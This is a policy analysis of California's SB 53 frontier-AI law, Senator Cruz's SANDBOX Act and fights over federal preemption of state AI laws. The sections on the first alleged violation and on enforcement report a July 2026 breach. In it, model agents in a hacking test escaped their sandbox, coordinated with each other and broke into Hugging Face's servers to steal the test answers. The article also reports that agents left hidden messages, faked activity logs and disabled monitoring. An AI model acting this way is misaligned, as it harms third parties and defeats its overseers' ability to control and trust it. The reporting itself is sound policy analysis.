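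The public also sees little of what companies tell the state. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, though they must describe and justify what they remove and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests. CalMatters noted that even copies sent to the governor and legislators may be redacted. The first annual summary, with companies' names removed, is due in 2027.

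Ziosi and colleagues defend the law as "a critical first step" because it should produce evidence on which legislators can base later rules. Their defence depends on whether the law does produce that evidence. They add that California still needs stronger evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents. Cuéllar, one of the co-authors, was partly judging a law built on his own group's advice, and he has since joined Anthropic.

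Others think even SB 53 requires too much. After the signing, Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said that regulating how companies develop AI could squeeze out start-ups and entrench the biggest firms. The bill's text gives little support to this view, since a start-up that stays below the threshold of 10^26 operations has no duties, and one that exceeds it but has modest revenue mostly has to publish basic facts and report disasters.

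The cost of complying with many different state laws is a better objection. So far, though, the laws are fairly similar, at least on incidents. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way California does, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

### The first alleged violation

Large developers needed a framework in place when the law took effect in January 2026. Anthropic had published one in December to comply, and OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the confidential channel the state opened for incident reports and internal-use summaries.

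In February, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities, Fortune reported (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI disputed this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Its response shows one difficulty in enforcing SB 53, because a company can dispute the meaning of rules it wrote itself.

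### The Hugging Face breach

A much larger test came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had confined them to a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. The models' agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the hacking test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack.

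At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been hurt, which ruled out the categories based on harm and left only the one for deception. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, were unsure whether that category applied, partly because public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

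Later in August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the case for deception much stronger than it was when Snow spoke. Whether the breach showed a materially higher catastrophic risk is still an open question, though hundreds of agents escaping their developer's control to attack another company is arguably good evidence that it did. But as Arnold and Llerena point out, officials often need a report before they can judge the risk, so it makes little sense to require proof of the risk first.

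The July 2025 version of SB 53 lacked this condition. It covered any deception that subverted a developer's controls, except in a test designed to provoke it, and a loss of control that damaged only property. Under that text, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the breach. Legislators removed both provisions while answering the industry's objections. This supports Edwards's view of the law more strongly than anything in his article, though he could not have known it at the time.

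Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He may well be right, because that bill did not require deception. But it did require a demonstrably higher risk of critical harm, which OpenAI could also have disputed.

Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". However, the annual review that the law provides for covers only the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer. Only the Legislature can widen the definition of a critical safety incident, since the review does not cover it and the Office of Emergency Services cannot widen it by regulation. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI itself called in August for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards".

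### Enforcement

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Incident reports are secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell. No penalty under the law appears in the coverage of the alleged violations.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the breach in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of being a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the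 community. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, neither of which SB 53's own penalty clause provides for.

OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. That behavior may come closer than the Hugging Face breach to the kind of deception SB 53 covers, if it happened during ordinary work and not in a test.

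### The 2026 laws on auditors

In 2026 Newsom signed two laws on independent checks of AI systems. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence and transparency. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, called it proof that California was taking the lead while Washington was "unable or unwilling" to, in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

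The two laws should make it easier to find a qualified auditor, but SB 53 doesn't require a developer to hire one. A 2025 California Legislature analysis of AB 1405 defined a "covered audit" as one required by another state law. If the final version kept that definition, the registry will have little effect on frontier developers until the Legislature restores the audits it removed from SB 53. It had planned to delay those audits until 2030 because there were too few auditors, and a working registry would weaken that reason.

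## Belanger's reporting on plans to waive or block AI rules

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act on September 10, 2025, while SB 53 was waiting for its final votes in Sacramento. Belanger's article on the act appeared the next day. She got the outline of the bill right but some of the details wrong, and her headline claimed more than the critics she quoted did.

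### How the waivers would work

In a regulatory sandbox, a company can try out a product for a limited time without obeying every rule that normally applies. Under Cruz's bill, the company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It would name the rules it wanted waived, describe the foreseeable risks and how it planned to reduce them, and explain why the benefits outweighed the risks. The agency responsible for each rule would then decide whether to waive it.

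Belanger explained all this correctly. Her account of the later steps differs in places from the bill as introduced, the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025):

| Step | Belanger's account | The bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| First deadline | Agencies review the request within 14 days | OSTP forwards the application to the agencies within 14 days |
| Agency's decision | 60 days, with one possible 30-day extension | 90 days, with one possible 30-day extension |
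| No answer in time | The request counts as approved | OSTP presumes the agency does not object and may proceed |
| Overruling an agency | OSTP can overrule it | OSTP's director can reverse a refusal on appeal |
| Length of a waiver | Two years, with up to four renewals, so ten years at most | The same |

Belanger may have worked from an earlier draft, or taken the 60 days from another step, such as the director's 60-day deadline for deciding an appeal. Public Citizen, one of the groups she quoted, gave the right figure in *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block*. The mistake matters because she argued that a "rushed review process" would leave officials too little time, especially at agencies that had recently lost staff. Three months, or four with an extension, is less of a rush. But an agency with many applications could still miss the deadline, and OSTP could then go ahead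 without it.

About seven months after applying, a company could be operating under a waiver that the responsible agency had rejected. After the initial 14 days, the agency could take its full 90 days to refuse. If the company appealed the same day, the director could take the full 60 days to side with it. OSTP would then have 45 days to supply the written agreement that the company must sign before the waiver takes effect, for a total of 209 days. Renewals would be easier to get because the agencies would have no vote, and the director would have to grant them unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and could not fix the breach.

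Belanger didn't mention that the director could also propose a waiver without a company's request, which helps the critics' case. If an agency refused, the director could appeal, and Kraus (2026) points out in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* that the director could also decide the appeal. Any company could then apply to use the waiver.

### Rules and statutes

Belanger's headline refers to "safety laws" and her article says companies could avoid "federal laws", but the bill would waive only the rules and guidance that federal agencies issue. As Kraus notes, it could not suspend a statute, cancel a state law or take away consumers' existing rights to sue.

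The protection this leaves depends on how Congress wrote each statute. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked the government to relax the rule that lenders must explain why they refused someone credit, because some AI models are too complex to explain. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself gives applicants a right to the reasons, so lenders would still have to explain refusals if an agency waived its rule.

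The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), by contrast, mainly forbids companies from collecting children's data in ways that break the Federal Trade Commission's regulations, so without the regulations there would be little left to enforce. Cruz's bill expressly covers rules that Congress ordered agencies to write. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a watchdog group, was therefore close to the truth when it warned that the bill could negate COPPA.

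Belanger also wrote that the main protection for consumers seemed to be a set of warnings about experimental products. This gives too little weight to the written agreement, which would set terms for reducing the risks the agency identified. A company that broke the terms would have 30 days to comply before the director could revoke its waiver. Belanger wrote that the 30 days would apply to any harmful incident, and that the public would hear of the incident and could comment. The bill requires companies to report incidents to the government within 72 hours, but it provides for public comment only on the process for judging applications.

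She could have used a gap in the bill's definition of economic damage, which covers only "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". An unfair refusal of a loan would not count, though an agency might be able to object to it as an unfair trade practice.

### The critics and the word "bribe"

According to the headline, critics warned that the bill "could let firms bribe Trump". In the article, Belanger wrote that critics feared companies "could bribe officials through political donations", but she did not name anyone who had said so. Nothing she quoted, including the statements by the Tech Oversight Project and Public Citizen, contains the word "bribe".

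The Tech Oversight Project came closest to alleging bribery. It called the bill a "sweetheart deal" and said that "Big Tech CEOs donating to Trump" would play by one set of rules and start-ups by another. That is an accusation of favouritism, whereas bribery is the crime of paying for an official act. The headline turned a fear about how officials might use a future programme into a much more specific claim.

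The fear has some basis in the bill's text. OSTP's director works for the president and could overrule an independent agency after deciding that a company's appeal "sufficiently addresses the concerns". The bill lists which decisions count as final, so that people could challenge them in court. The list includes agency decisions and renewals, but it is unclear whether it includes the director's reversals. But the director would have to name every successful applicant in a yearly report to Congress and hand over all the paperwork, which would make favours easier to spot. Belanger did not mention this requirement.

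Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, worried instead that temporary waivers would become permanent. Every year OSTP would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend, and both chambers could approve the changes by simple majority, with no filibuster in the Senate. Congress would rely on the office that ran the programme to say whether it had gone well.

The Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that informs the public about AI risks, told Belanger that Cruz had chosen the wrong time to remove oversight. It cited Meta's chatbots, which had behaved inappropriately with children, and a child who died after using ChatGPT to research suicide. These cases are a good reason to distrust the companies' promises, but weaker evidence for keeping any particular federal rule, since the existing rules had not prevented them.

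### The supporters' case

Cruz argued that many federal rules predate AI and force developers to design worse products just to comply. He also warned in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* that a Chinese victory in AI could lead to a world order "built on surveillance and coercion". NetChoice, a trade association for large technology companies, said the bill balanced "room to experiment" with "necessary safeguards".

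Belanger gave the most space to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank (her article spells the name "Therrier"). He argued that agencies rarely revisit their rules, so old ones can block useful products in health care, transport and finance. The piece she drew on, R Street's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found agencies had never updated 68 percent of federal regulations. Belanger left out this figure, which doesn't show how many of those regulations are outdated, because a rule can go unchanged for decades and still work.

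Kraus gives better examples, such as transport rules, which often assume that a vehicle has a human driver. That assumption makes little sense for a self-driving car, but such a car arguably needs new standards, and Kraus criticises the bill for doing nothing to favour rewriting a rule over dropping it. Cruz's committee cites precedents of varying scope in its press release. Britain's 2016 sandbox covered only financial technology, while Utah opened one to all industries in 2021. Utah's is the closer model for the SANDBOX Act, which would cover almost every federal rule that affects an AI product.

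The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework*, which may have been published after Belanger's article, includes Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz, a start-up investor that had fought SB 1047. So the largest companies wanted the bill, as its critics said, but at least one prominent backer of smaller companies did not expect it to hurt them.

### Cruz's framework and state laws

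Cruz released the bill together with a broader framework for AI policy. The third of the framework's five "pillars" is federal standards to prevent "burdensome" state regulation. The framework isn't a bill and has no legal force. The SANDBOX Act itself would not change state laws, and would require OSTP to cooperate with states that run their own sandboxes.

Belanger distinguished fairly well between waiving AI rules and blocking them. She wrote that the framework would block state rules, described the SANDBOX Act as its first step, and predicted that later bills would go after state laws. The Tech Oversight Project was less careful. Its newsletter from the following week, *Ted Cruz AI Moratorium Reboot, Whistleblowers Testify About Meta Cover-Up*, presented the SANDBOX Act as a new version of the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Cruz had backed that summer. The Senate had rejected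 the moratorium 99 to 1, and Cruz had voted against it in the end.

### What Belanger emphasised

About a quarter of the article's paragraphs set out the case for the bill, mostly in the words of Cruz and Thierer. Critics get more space, and the article opens and closes with them. Even under the heading about supporters, more than half of the paragraphs cover objections or the protections that critics wanted to keep. Belanger's own wording also favours the critics, as when she writes that Cruz's framework "unsurprisingly" blocks state rules and that his programme "supposedly" gives developers space to test. A reader could still learn from the article why someone might support the bill.

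Belanger stressed harms from ordinary products, especially chatbots that mislead or endanger children. She did not discuss weapons or AI that escapes human control. Edwards had treated SB 1047 partly as a response to science fiction, but no one could dismiss a child's death as science fiction. Belanger cited Illinois's ban on AI therapy and California's companion-chatbot bill as examples of state protection, and she covered the California bill's signing a month later.

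She did not mention SB 53, which passed the California Legislature two days after her article appeared. The omission is understandable, since that bill dealt with a different kind of danger and the SANDBOX Act could not have waived it. But SB 53 was a good example of the state laws that Cruz's framework threatened. The Tech Oversight Project complained that late amendments had removed outside audits from the chatbot bill. Legislators had also removed them from SB 53.

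### The SANDBOX Act since 2025

The bill has made little progress, although Cruz chairs the committee responsible for it. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act*, lists no co-sponsors and no action since the bill's introduction in September 2025. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

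Opponents have continued to argue against the SANDBOX Act. Dozens of groups signed the Center for Progressive Reform's *Joint Letter to Congress Opposing the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750)* in December 2025, and the Center for American Progress published *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* in September 2026. In August 2026, Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Letter to Congress Opposing “AI Sandbox” Provision in CLARITY Act* objected to a similar provision in a bill on cryptocurrency markets.

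### Federal preemption in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI laws either. After supporters failed to add one to the annual defence bill, President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order did not cancel any state law. In general, only Congress, or an agency using power Congress has given it, can do that. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, made this objection at the time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

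In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. Colorado had already replaced its act with a milder one. Lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may have contributed to that decision, though no court had yet ruled on them. The pressure had less effect elsewhere, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI.

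xAI had less success in California. In March 2026, as Ars reported in *Musk fails to block California data disclosure law*, a judge refused to suspend AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, while the company's challenge continues. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals".

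The proposals in Congress could affect SB 53 more directly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an early plan by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. SB 53 covers all of these except auditing. Because the bill bars only "new" obligations, it might not affect duties already in force, but it could stop California from restoring the audits or widening the definition of a reportable incident. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state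 laws.

In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption" instead, under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. This test is harder to apply when laws differ in more than one respect. Suppose a federal law gave developers 30 days to report an incident but covered serious breaches in which nobody was hurt. SB 53 allows only 15 days, but California officials decided that it did not cover the Hugging Face breach. Someone would have to decide which law was more protective, and Broadband Breakfast lists "who decides" as one of the unsettled questions. The bill's sponsors will have to deal with that question in a House that Democrats control from January.
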